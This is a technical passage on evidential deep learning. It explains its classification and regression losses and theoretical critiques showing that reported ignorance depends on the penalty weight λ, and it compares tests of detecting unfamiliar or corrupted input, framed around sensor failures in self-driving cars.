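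The variance term shrinks as S grows, so this loss rewards more evidence even if the evidence does nothing to identify the class. A penalty on misleading evidence counteracts this:

λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and α̃ is a copy of α with the correct class reset to 1. Only evidence for incorrect classes therefore adds to the penalty, which is zero only when there is no such evidence. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. If the full penalty applied from the start, the network might converge too early to zero evidence for examples that it could later have learned to classify.

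The table shows both parts of the loss for three evenly split outputs when the correct answer is "pedestrian".

| α | Ignorance K/S | Squared-error loss | Penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.05 | 0.68 | 3.18 |

The penalty changes the best of the three outputs from (20, 20, 20) to (1, 1, 1). Suppose the training set has thousands of truly ambiguous shapes like this one, a third of them in each class, so that the uncertainty is all noise. With λ = 1, the evenly split output with the lowest average loss has an α of about 1.07 for each class, which is an ignorance of 0.94. With λ = 0.01, the best α is about 15 and the ignorance is 0.07. *probly* (2026) uses λ = 1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger collection. This dependence on a setting is one reason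 to doubt that the reported value measures ignorance, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) reports similar doubts about evidential methods in general.

The loss also covers only the training examples. Nothing in it forces the evidence down on an empty point cloud, so low evidence there depends on how the network generalizes. The evidential network generalized well when Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten 1. Its ignorance rose sharply after about 50 degrees, whereas an ordinary network confidently labeled the image a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees. But Gao and colleagues also cite a finding that the original method stays confident on unfamiliar input. Some later versions therefore train on unfamiliar examples, real or artificially generated, and reward high ignorance on them. For a vehicle, these examples could be drives with the lidar blanked out. The ignorance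 output would then be partly a trained fault detector, most dependable for the faults that engineers included in training.

### Steering angles and positions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so there are no classes to collect evidence for. An ordinary regression network can be trained to output a mean μ and a variance σ², which captures data noise but not ignorance. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, treat μ and σ² as unknown too. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution over the possible means and variances:

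μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν) and σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The α here is a single number, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters. The last layer keeps ν and β above 0 and α above 1. The results follow from standard formulas:

prediction = γ

data noise = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

model ignorance = Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

Suppose the network outputs γ = 10 degrees, α = 3 and β = 8. The variance from data noise is then 4 square degrees (a standard deviation of 2 degrees). The variance from ignorance is 0.25 square degrees (a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees) if ν is 16, and 16 square degrees (a standard deviation of 4 degrees) if ν is 0.25.

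The two measures differ only by the factor ν, just as the average of ν independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/ν. So ν acts as the number of measurements behind the predicted mean, and a value of 0.25 would mean less than one measurement. The two measures are therefore not independent, and ignorance rises relative to noise only when ν falls. If a lidar failure doubles β but leaves ν unchanged, noise and ignorance both double, and a controller could not detect the increase in ignorance from their ratio.

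An obstacle's position has at least two coordinates. A network can output four numbers for each coordinate, or it can use the extension in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021), which handles several quantities jointly.

Training again combines a term for fit with a penalty. Averaging over all the means and variances that the four outputs allow gives a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. Its center is γ, its squared scale is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom. The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this curve's height at the true value y. With Ω = 2β(1 + ν), that is:

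L = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)²ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

Here Γ is the gamma function. The loss is low if the curve is narrow and the prediction is right. A wrong prediction raises the loss less if the curve is wide. But β and ν affect the curve only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so very different mixtures of noise and ignorance can fit the data equally well. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) calls this problem a degeneracy.

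The penalty lowers the evidence where the error is large:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues call 2ν + α the total evidence. They could not reuse the classification penalty because the divergence from a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. If the prediction is 5 degrees off, their penalty for the outputs above is 175λ with ν = 16 but only 17.5λ with ν = 0.25. The penalty is zero for a perfect prediction, whatever the evidence.

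Amini and colleagues found that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that too large a value inflates its uncertainty. They list the need to tune λ among the method's main limitations. The right value also depends on the units. Five degrees is 0.087 radians, so the penalty for the same steering error is 57 times smaller in radians, while the likelihood loss changes only by a constant.

On nine small benchmark datasets, the evidential network was faster than dropout and ensembles. It took about 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds per prediction, while the other two methods took about 3 to 4 milliseconds with five runs in parallel.

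### Evidence that nobody counted

The idea that an evidential classifier's output represents belief plus ignorance comes from belief functions, and the classifier's formulas for b_k and u are the ones subjective logic applies to counts of observations. Evidential regression takes less from belief functions, and Gao and colleagues note that it does not originate in subjective logic, although it has a similar motivation.

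When a classifier outputs 19 units of evidence for "cyclist", it has computed that number from the image, using weights trained to reduce the loss, rather than counted 19 similar cyclists in its training data. The same is true of ν. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on medical CT scans, calls such outputs "operational evidential quantities" and judges them by how useful they are, for example by whether they are calibrated and correlate with the error.

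In some settings, a system can actually count its observations. *HERE* (2026) describes a robot that maps its surroundings and uses its observations to update the parameters of a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution by Bayes' rule. Each new observation adds exactly 1 to the equivalent of ν, so ignorance has to fall in places the robot has observed and stay high elsewhere. A steering network has no such guarantee, because it receives each image only once and so has no repeated observations to count.

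### Ignorance as distance from stored examples

Thierry Denœux, a researcher on belief functions, had proposed a different kind of evidential network in 2000. It stores a set of prototypes, typical examples that it learns from the training data, and treats the closeness of a new input to each prototype as evidence. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, set out the steps. For an input at distance d from a prototype, the support is:

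s = a · exp(−(ηd)²)

The network learns a, which lies between 0 and 1, and η, which controls how quickly support falls with distance. Each prototype then yields a mass function:

m(class k) = h_k · s and m(Ω) = 1 − s

where h_k is the degree to which the prototype belongs to class k. Dempster's rule combines the mass functions from all the prototypes.

Suppose a network has one pedestrian prototype and one cyclist prototype, both with a = 0.95 and η = 0.5. An input at distance 1 from the pedestrian prototype and 2 from the cyclist prototype gets supports of 0.74 and 0.35. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.65 for pedestrian, 0.12 for cyclist and 0.23 for ignorance. If the input is at least 6 away from both prototypes, each support is at most about 0.0001 and the ignorance is above 0.999. This follows from the formula, so the network doesn't need to be trained on such distant inputs to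 report ignorance about them.

Sensoy's network can assign more evidence to an input far from the training data than to a familiar one. Its last layer multiplies features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the image, by fixed weights. Doubling all the features therefore roughly doubles any positive evidence, even when the input is unlike the training data.

The distance-based guarantee has limits too. Tong and colleagues put the prototypes on top of a deep network, so d is a distance between features, not between images. If the earlier layers turn an empty point cloud into features resembling those of an open road, the ignorance will be low. Dempster's rule also treats the prototypes as independent sources, so many weak resemblances can add up to strong support. Twenty prototypes of the same class, each giving a support of 0.1, leave an ignorance of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

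### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

The original methods are still in use. *probly* keeps the 2018 loss but computes evidence with an exponential function, and *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses the regression loss unchanged, with λ = 0.1. Most newer versions change either the training or the source of the evidence.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) addresses a training failure in which the network cannot learn from the examples it finds hardest. If the network outputs zero evidence for an example, the slope of the loss is also zero, so the example has no effect on the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original method reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below a softmax network. Pandey and colleagues add a term that rewards evidence for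 the correct class, so that zero-evidence examples affect the weights again. For a vehicle, this could reduce false alarms on difficult but familiar scenes, though it does not directly address unfamiliar ones.

R-EDL, another modification, makes the prior weight W adjustable and drops the variance term from the loss. With one unit of evidence for each of three classes, W = 3 gives an ignorance of 0.5 and W = 1 gives 0.25.

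Density-based versions change where the evidence comes from. They estimate how common inputs like the current one were in training, and lower the evidence for rare ones. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, come closest to restoring the idea of counting. Their evidence for class k is:

e_k = n · p(x) · p(k | x)

where n is the size of the training set, p(x) is the estimated density of training inputs around x, and p(k | x) comes from an ordinary classifier. The product approximates the number of nearby training examples in class k. With 57 nearby examples split evenly among three classes, α is (20, 20, 20), and with three it is (2, 2, 2), so the worked example finally has its intended meaning.

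Carlotti and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its ignorance was higher on photographs of house numbers. Their method's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for an ensemble and 0.75 for the original method, whose results varied widely between runs. Without the density estimate, their method's AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, although its accuracy hardly changed. Nearly all the ability to recognize unfamiliar input therefore came from the density estimate. It may help with corrupted data that look unusual, but it does not help with a frozen lidar scan, which looks ordinary.

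The quality of the density estimate is now the main concern. An older version, DAEDL, fits the estimate separately after training. *GEM-FI* (2026) criticizes this separation and builds a measure of support into the network.

Yoon and Kim replace the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks. It can represent a case where a shape is almost certainly either a pedestrian or a cyclist, without assigning a probability in between. Prediction takes only 1.3% longer than with the original method. They trained networks on 500 to 50,000 images and found that their measure of ignorance fell steadily as the data grew, as model ignorance should by definition. With the original method and DAEDL, the trend was inconsistent.

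Regression has its own version of the zero-evidence problem. When α is close to 1, the predicted noise is very large and the slope of the loss is nearly zero, so the network can get stuck there. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Gao et al., 2024) addresses this by adding the term −|y − γ| · log(exp(α − 1) − 1) to the loss. With the usual last layer, the logarithm equals the raw output from which the network computes α. The term therefore pushes that output up with a strength that depends only on the error, so the push does not vanish as α approaches 1. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates the severity of depression from audio and video, discusses a related remedy. It also combines Normal-Inverse-Gamma outputs from several kinds of data, as a car might combine steering estimates from camera and lidar.

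*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) changes the penalty on large errors by replacing the total evidence 2ν + α with the divergence from a reference distribution that has α = 1 but the same γ and ν as the network's output. Because ν is shared, it cancels out of the divergence. The new penalty therefore acts on α and β, which affect noise and ignorance equally, but not directly on ν, the only parameter that separates them.

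## Mathematical analysis of what evidential training can learn

Training data do not include a correct amount of evidence for each input, so the ignorance that an evidential network outputs depends on its training loss. Several research groups have calculated which output minimizes that loss and found that, on familiar input, its ignorance depends on a setting the developer chooses, not on the amount of training data. The calculations are much less informative about failed sensors because they apply only to inputs like those in the training data.

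### Why training needs a penalty

Suppose a coin has come up heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A reasonable estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7, with a lot of uncertainty. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the estimate is the same, but the uncertainty should be far smaller. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that training with a loss that has no penalty does not produce this difference in uncertainty. The squared-error loss includes the variance of the predicted distribution over the chance of heads, so any spread increases the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the output expresses complete certainty that the chance is 0.7, whether there have been ten tosses or ten thousand.

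More data would not correct this, because we can check the estimate of 0.7 against the tosses, but they contain no true value for the ignorance. Bengs and colleagues point out that ignorance depends on the learner's model assumptions and prior knowledge, among other things, and is not a property of the data or the process that generates them. A more flexible model has more possibilities to rule out, so its ignorance should be greater after the same ten tosses.

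### The fixed target

Evidential losses therefore include a penalty that pulls the output back towards ignorance. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where the two forces balance. The calculation is easiest for the logarithmic version of the loss:

L = E[−log π_y] + λ · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀) )

Here π is a set of class probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, y is the correct class, and α₀ is the prior, usually 1 for every class. The developer chooses λ. Let η(x) be the true label distribution for input x, so that an ambiguous shape might have η = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Averaged over the labels that occur at x, the loss becomes:

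average L = λ · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀ + η(x)/λ) ) + constant

The two terms merge because a Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the class probabilities, and the first term only raises those powers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best output is:

α = α₀ + η(x)/λ

The size of the training set does not appear in this formula. With K classes and a prior of 1 for each, the total S is K + 1/λ, and the ignorance on every familiar input tends to K/(K + 1/λ). For ten classes this gives:

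| λ | Evidence (1/λ) | Ignorance on familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

Changing λ from 0.01 to 0.1 thus raises the ignorance from 0.09 to 0.5, and no amount of extra data would lower it.

Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, m similar examples give α₀ + mη, so the evidence grows with each example. Bayes' rule applies the prior once, whereas the evidential loss applies it again for every example, so the prior's weight grows as fast as the data. The two agree only if λ = 1/m, but m varies from input to input. It might be 10,000 for a car seen from behind and 10 for an overturned truck, yet with λ = 0.01 the target gives both 100 units of evidence.

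The theorem applies to belief matching, Posterior Networks, Natural Posterior Networks, and the "reverse" form of prior networks, which also train on unfamiliar examples. Researchers had derived these losses from different principles, but Shen and colleagues show that they are equivalent on familiar data. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, though no closed formula for that target exists. The theorem covers neither a variant based on Fisher information nor Amini and colleagues' regression loss.

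The table does not fully apply to the original 2018 method, because Shen and colleagues write its penalty as acting on all the evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempted evidence for the correct class. With that exemption, the best output has a different value but still does not depend on the amount of data, because the average loss at an input contains only η(x) and λ. If an input always has the same label, evidence for that label is not penalized, and the best ignorance is 0 whether there is one example or a million.

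The formula for the target also implies that the reported data noise is wrong. If an input always has the same label, its true noise is zero. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the target for such an input is 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. Under the variance split from the previous section, a network that matched this target would report a noise of 0.15. With λ = 0.1, it would report 0.64.

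This analysis assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, so Shen and colleagues also tested its conclusions experimentally. They trained several of these methods on training sets of increasing size and measured the average ignorance on held-out examples. They calculated ignorance as mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of predictions drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Accuracy rose with more data, but ignorance stayed almost constant and never approached zero. In a separate test, the reported data noise changed with λ, as the theorem predicts. Both results held on real data and on synthetic points in a plane.

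Shen and colleagues also found that two of the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly took the entropy of an infinitely narrow distribution to be 0 instead of minus infinity. The theorem about penalties that are too small no longer holds. The other theorem was that ignorance fails to vanish with unlimited data if the penalty is too large, but this is true for any positive penalty.

### A detector of unfamiliar input

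If the ignorance does not measure what the network has learned, something else must explain its success at recognizing unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with an energy-based detector from 2020. That detector is an ordinary classifier that also computes a score called the energy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its raw outputs. Training lowers the energy on familiar inputs and raises it on unfamiliar ones.

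In an evidential network, −log S can serve as the energy. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the target on familiar input is −log 110, or about −4.7. An input with no evidence has an energy of −log 10, or about −2.3. Detection depends on the gap between these values. A smaller λ widens the gap by lowering the target on familiar input, which is about −9.2 at λ = 0.0001.

Two experiments support this interpretation. Shen and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always improved detection. They also replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error that pulls log α towards the logarithm of a fixed target. Detection was about as good, so the theory behind the original loss seems to contribute little to detection.

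The comparison is closest for prior networks, which train on unfamiliar examples and so have a loss term that raises the energy on them. Most evidential losses have no such term.

### Regression: one fit, many splits

The regression loss has a different problem, the degeneracy described in the previous section. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, examined what follows when β and ν affect the fit only through β(1 + ν)/ν. Adding the formulas for data noise and ignorance shows what this means for a controller:

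noise + ignorance = β(1 + ν) / (ν(α − 1))

For a given α, the data therefore determine the sum of the two but not how that sum is divided between them. In the table, α is 3, variances are in square degrees, and every row describes exactly the same predicted curve for a steering angle.

| ν | β | Data noise | Ignorance | Penalty per degree of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.5λ |
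| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5λ |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 11λ |
| 16 | 3.76 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 35λ |

Every row fits any set of recorded steering angles equally well, however large the set. Only the penalty differs between rows, and it is always lower when ν is smaller. If training ran to completion, ν would fall to zero and the network would attribute all its uncertainty to ignorance, whatever the data.

In practice, training stops long before that. The penalty pushes ν down at a rate proportional to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network fits badly, and mostly in the first passes through the data. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the reported ignorance reflects how slowly the network learned to fit each region. Slow learning is a plausible stand-in for ignorance, since rare inputs probably take longer to learn. It also makes the reported value depend on the learning rate and on when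 training stops.

To test the stand-in, they repeated an experiment from Amini and colleagues' paper. The network had to learn the curve y = x³ from 1,000 points between −4 and 4, with noise of standard deviation 3. Over 50 training runs, the ignorance was high outside that range, as it should be, but the reported noise peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3. The width of the whole predicted curve was about right, so most of the noise must have been counted as ignorance.

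Another test used data with a narrow peak in the middle and 100 times more noise variance on the right than on the left. The network fitted the peak badly on both sides, so its estimate of ignorance there should have been symmetric. Instead, the network counted some of the noise as ignorance, which made the estimate asymmetric. Dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the predicted curve largely fixed this. The equivalent in a car would be a network that reports ignorance on a familiar road because rain has made the measurements noisier.

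Meinert and colleagues propose measuring ignorance by 1/√ν and noise by the width of the curve. This worked on the synthetic data, but less well when a network had to estimate depth from single photographs of indoor scenes. There, 1/√ν was less useful than the original measure of ignorance, which was nearly identical to the total width and so had worked well without separating noise from ignorance. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes do not solve the underlying problem.

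### Whether a better loss could exist

These results concern particular losses and leave open whether a better loss would solve the problem. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic loss, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected score by announcing 70%. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could similarly reward a model for reporting its own ignorance accurately.

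In the three-class example from the previous section, Dir(2, 2, 2) represents ignorance and Dir(20, 20, 20) represents noise, but under both beliefs the next label is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a signpost with probability one third each. Training compares the output with one label at a time, so every possible output has the same expected loss under both beliefs, and whichever output is best for one is also best for the other. A loss of this kind therefore cannot train a model to output Dir(2, 2, 2) for ignorance and Dir(20, 20, 20) for noise.

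Under certain conditions, the 2023 theorems rule out even losses for which the true belief only ties for the best score. The classification theorem covers losses that either always favor a higher average probability on the correct answer or sometimes favor a more spread-out distribution even when that lowers this probability. Bengs and colleagues say that their conditions do not cover every conceivable loss. Amini and colleagues' regression loss does meet them.

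They trace the problem to the training data. A network would need a sample of probabilities to learn a distribution over probabilities, but the training set contains only outcomes. They conclude that learning about ignorance has to be Bayesian, starting from a prior that influences the answer.

### Relative and absolute ignorance

Critics have no true value to compare reported ignorance with, so they need another standard for judging it. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a practical one. The evaluator trains an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size, and records its predictions for one input. If the predictions vary widely, a network trained on only one of those sets should report high ignorance. The paper calls the distribution of these predictions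 the reference distribution.

Computing the reference requires unlimited fresh data, so the researchers used a simulation. Each input was a number x, and the chance of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. Training inputs covered only half the test range. The researchers built the reference from 100 resampled training sets and compared it with evidential classifiers trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

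One type of evidential loss produced almost complete certainty without a penalty. Adding a penalty widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not noticeably help.

Another type of loss scores only the average prediction, so it gives (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) the same score. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks with this loss on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights, the amounts of evidence varied greatly. Adding a penalty reduced the variation.

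They describe the effect of λ as an "uncertainty budget" because it fixes the total ignorance over the training examples, and training changes only how that total is distributed. The distribution may still be informative, with more ignorance on stranger inputs. In their view, the ignorance values are meaningful only as a ranking, which is all that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. This probably explains why evidential methods do well at that task.

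A controller can work with a ranking if engineers set the threshold using recordings from working sensors, for example at the level that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. They would have to reset the threshold whenever they retrained the network, because a rule such as "slow down above 0.3" has no fixed meaning.

Fusion rules have stricter requirements because they do arithmetic on the masses. Suppose a camera network with λ = 0.01 and a lidar network with λ = 0.1 each sort objects into ten classes. On equally familiar and clear input, the camera's target is 100 units of evidence and the lidar's is 10. Cumulative fusion adds these, so the camera outweighs the lidar ten to one only because of a training setting. If the camera's data are plausible but wrong, the fused result will follow the camera. Anyone combining evidential outputs with Dempster's rule or subjective logic would first have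 to put them on a common scale.

### Training examples that stay unlearned

Training may also fail to reach the target, for example because of the zero-evidence problem from the previous section, which Pandey and Yu described in 2023. In a 2025 follow-up, Pandey and colleagues prove that this problem occurs with all three functions that networks commonly use to turn raw outputs into evidence.

If the function cuts negative values to zero, a zero-evidence example gives no learning signal. Softplus and the exponential never reach zero evidence, but their signal fades as they approach it. The exponential's signal includes the evidence as a factor, which is 100 times smaller at 0.01 units of evidence than at 1 unit. Even so, the exponential gives the strongest signal of the three near zero evidence.

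Zero evidence is the right output for unfamiliar input, and the penalty is designed to encourage it. But the network can also output zero evidence for difficult training examples. High ignorance may therefore mean either that the training data contained nothing similar or that it contained many similar examples and the network failed to learn from them. For instance, a car might slow down in every tunnel because its network failed to learn from the many tunnels in its training data.

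### Replies to the criticism

Meinert and colleagues criticize evidential methods but still see a use for them. They note that the exact value of the ignorance estimate matters less if the only response to high ignorance is to reject the network's decision and hand over to a human. A heuristic that needs no unfamiliar training examples is then still valuable. This applies to a car that asks its driver to take over, but not to one that uses the estimate to set how much weight each sensor gets.

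Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method on theoretical grounds. They interpret the evidence as counts the network has learned to predict, and 1/λ as the weight of each observation relative to the prior. A full Bayesian treatment would include uncertainty about the network's weights. An evidential network has only one set of weights, so they argue that K/S represents only the uncertainty about the class probabilities given those weights. They show that mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large, and therefore proportional to K/S.

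The approximation is reasonable even with no evidence. For ten classes, it then gives 0.45, while the exact value is 0.37. But Liu and colleagues accept that this uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. Their reply defines the uncertainty consistently, but the definition differs from the one used here for model ignorance.

Other papers use the method as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges that its training does not, in theory, lead to the right distribution. It adds a reward for spreading belief over several explanations and stops training early, before the distribution can collapse to a single point. The criticism has also spread beyond evidential networks. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) cites Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman's February 2026 position paper, whose title calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally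 incomplete".

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training the evidential network on the predictions of other networks. They train 100 ordinary networks, each on a different random 80% of the training data. They then train a single evidential network to output, for each training input, a Dirichlet distribution that matches the 100 predictions. Earlier versions of this method, called distillation, used ordinary ensembles or dropout instead of random subsets. The 100 predictions provide the sample of probabilities that Bengs and colleagues found missing, so the impossibility result for losses based on single labels does not apply.

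With this method, the ignorance fell steadily as the training set grew. The method was only slightly better than the best ordinary evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, but the improvement was larger on CIFAR-100. The car would still run only one network, but the developer would have to train 100 networks first. The developer could train fewer, but detection was better with more.

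### Failed sensors

None of these results determines what an evidential network outputs when a sensor fails. The formula for the target does not apply to an empty point cloud if the training data include none. The ignorance for such an input could rise to nearly 1 or stay at 0.09, depending on the network's structure and how it generalizes.

A small experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that ignorance may not rise away from the training data. They trained networks on 1,000 points from three clusters in a plane and mapped the ignorance over the surrounding area. Belief matching, which uses neither a density estimate nor unfamiliar training examples, could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them.

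Density estimates helped on those points but were less reliable on images. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network that compresses each image to two features. It assigned high ignorance to the empty parts of the feature space, as intended, but it mapped unfamiliar images to the same area as familiar ones. An empty point cloud could also be mapped to the same area as familiar inputs.

Distillation does not remove the gap either. The single network learns how much the 100 networks disagree on the training inputs, so it would also extrapolate on an empty point cloud. Adding recordings with simulated faults to the distillation step might fix this. These recordings would not need correct labels, because the 100 networks provide the targets. But this would help only if those networks disagree on the faulty data, and they might all output straight-ahead steering when the point cloud is empty.

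Engineers could also include failures in ordinary evidential training. But if they add drives with a blank lidar as normal labeled examples, the theorem applies to those drives too. For a ten-class network with λ = 0.01, the target ignorance is 0.09, the same as for a working lidar. To get high ignorance, they need a separate loss term that penalizes high evidence on those frames, as prior networks have. That approach can be fragile. In Shen and colleagues' tests of a prior network, detection depended on the network's architecture and improved when they removed its batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

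For a frozen lidar, the theorem predicts a target ignorance of 0.09, the same as for a live scan, because the repeated scan is familiar input.

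## Tests on recorded data: does the uncertainty rise on unfamiliar or corrupted input?

Researchers test evidential networks on recorded data because the mathematics does not determine what a network outputs on input unlike its training data. In most tests, they train a network on one dataset and then give it two groups of new inputs. One group comes from the same dataset, and the other is unfamiliar or corrupted, such as pictures from a different dataset or blurred copies of normal ones. They record the network's ignorance value for each input and calculate how well these values separate the two groups, usually as an AUROC.

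Tests on recorded data are inexpensive, and every method can be run on exactly the same inputs. But AUROC depends only on how the uncertainty ranks those inputs, so a network that assigns an ignorance of 0.90 to every input from a healthy sensor and 0.91 to every input from a failed one gets a perfect score of 1.

An alarm with a high AUROC can also miss many failures. Suppose the ignorance is normally distributed with the same standard deviation on healthy and failed frames, and the AUROC is 0.96. If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of healthy frames exceed it, the alarm catches about 56% of failed frames. At one false alarm per 10,000 healthy frames, it catches about 11%.

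These tests usually use single images in no particular order, so they do not measure how soon the ignorance rises after a fault begins. They also do not measure the effect on driving, because a recording stays the same whether or not the car would have slowed down.

### Photographs as a reference point

The detection scores that Shen and colleagues published in 2024 are a useful reference point, although they come from image classification, not driving. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images of house numbers and clothing, photographs from another collection, and copies of the normal test images corrupted by blurring, shuffling the pixels or changing the contrast. The table gives the AUROC of the original evidential method, averaged over five runs.

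| Training set | House numbers | Clothing | Other photographs | Corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The method detects corruption almost perfectly with ten classes but no better than chance with 100. The network trained on CIFAR-100 may have learned so little evidence for normal images that it already assigned them high ignorance, leaving no gap between them and corrupted images. Whatever the reason, a good score on one type of corruption is weak evidence that the method will detect the same corruption in a network trained for a different task.

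The formula for ignorance can affect the score as much as the network does. When Shen and colleagues calculated ignorance as mutual information, Natural Posterior Networks, which use a density estimate, scored between 0.15 and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. This is far worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar images got lower ignorance than the familiar ones. The same networks scored between 0.55 and 0.70 with differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. For the original evidential method, the choice of formula made almost no difference.

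### Unfamiliar objects in traffic

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on driving data. The networks combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings and label each cell as vehicle or background. On nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, the map covers 100 by 100 meters in cells half a meter wide.

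The unfamiliar objects were motorcycles in two sets of real recordings, nuScenes and Lyft, and deer in scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The team removed every frame with a motorcycle from the real training data, then measured whether the cells occupied by the unfamiliar object got higher uncertainty than the other cells.

The study compared a standard evidential network with four alternatives. Two of them, the entropy of the class probabilities and the energy score described in the previous section, need only one ordinary network. Entropy is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The other two alternatives were an ensemble of three networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. The table gives AUROCs for two network designs, Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS) and Cross-View Transformer (CVT).

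| Method | nuScenes, LSS | nuScenes, CVT | CARLA, LSS | CARLA, CVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Dropout | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Evidential | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Energy, trained with stand-ins | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Evidential, trained with stand-ins | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

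For the last two rows, the team also trained the networks on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects. These were bicycles in nuScenes and bears, horses, cows and elephants in CARLA. An extra loss term trained the evidential network to output no evidence for the stand-ins' cells.

Without stand-ins, the evidential network was best in only one of the four columns. The entropy of an ordinary network scored higher in six of the seven combinations of dataset and network design that Yu and colleagues tested. Entropy is supposed to measure data noise, so this is a poor result for a method promoted for measuring ignorance separately.

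The ensemble and dropout did even worse, mostly scoring below 0.5. This is surprising, since an ensemble scored 0.96 in the house-number test by Carlotti and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the task. Yu and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed about the most likely label. If all three networks confidently label a motorcycle as background, they do not disagree, but they may disagree about the exact edges of an ordinary car. The ensemble's small size may also have contributed.

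Evidential networks were still faster than the ensemble and dropout. With LSS, one evidential prediction took 55 milliseconds, compared with 147 for the ensemble, 457 for dropout and 54 for the energy score.

Stand-ins raised the evidential network's AUROC by 0.17 to 0.29, a much larger effect than the choice between evidence and energy. With stand-ins, the evidential network was clearly better than the energy score on nuScenes but slightly worse on CARLA with LSS.

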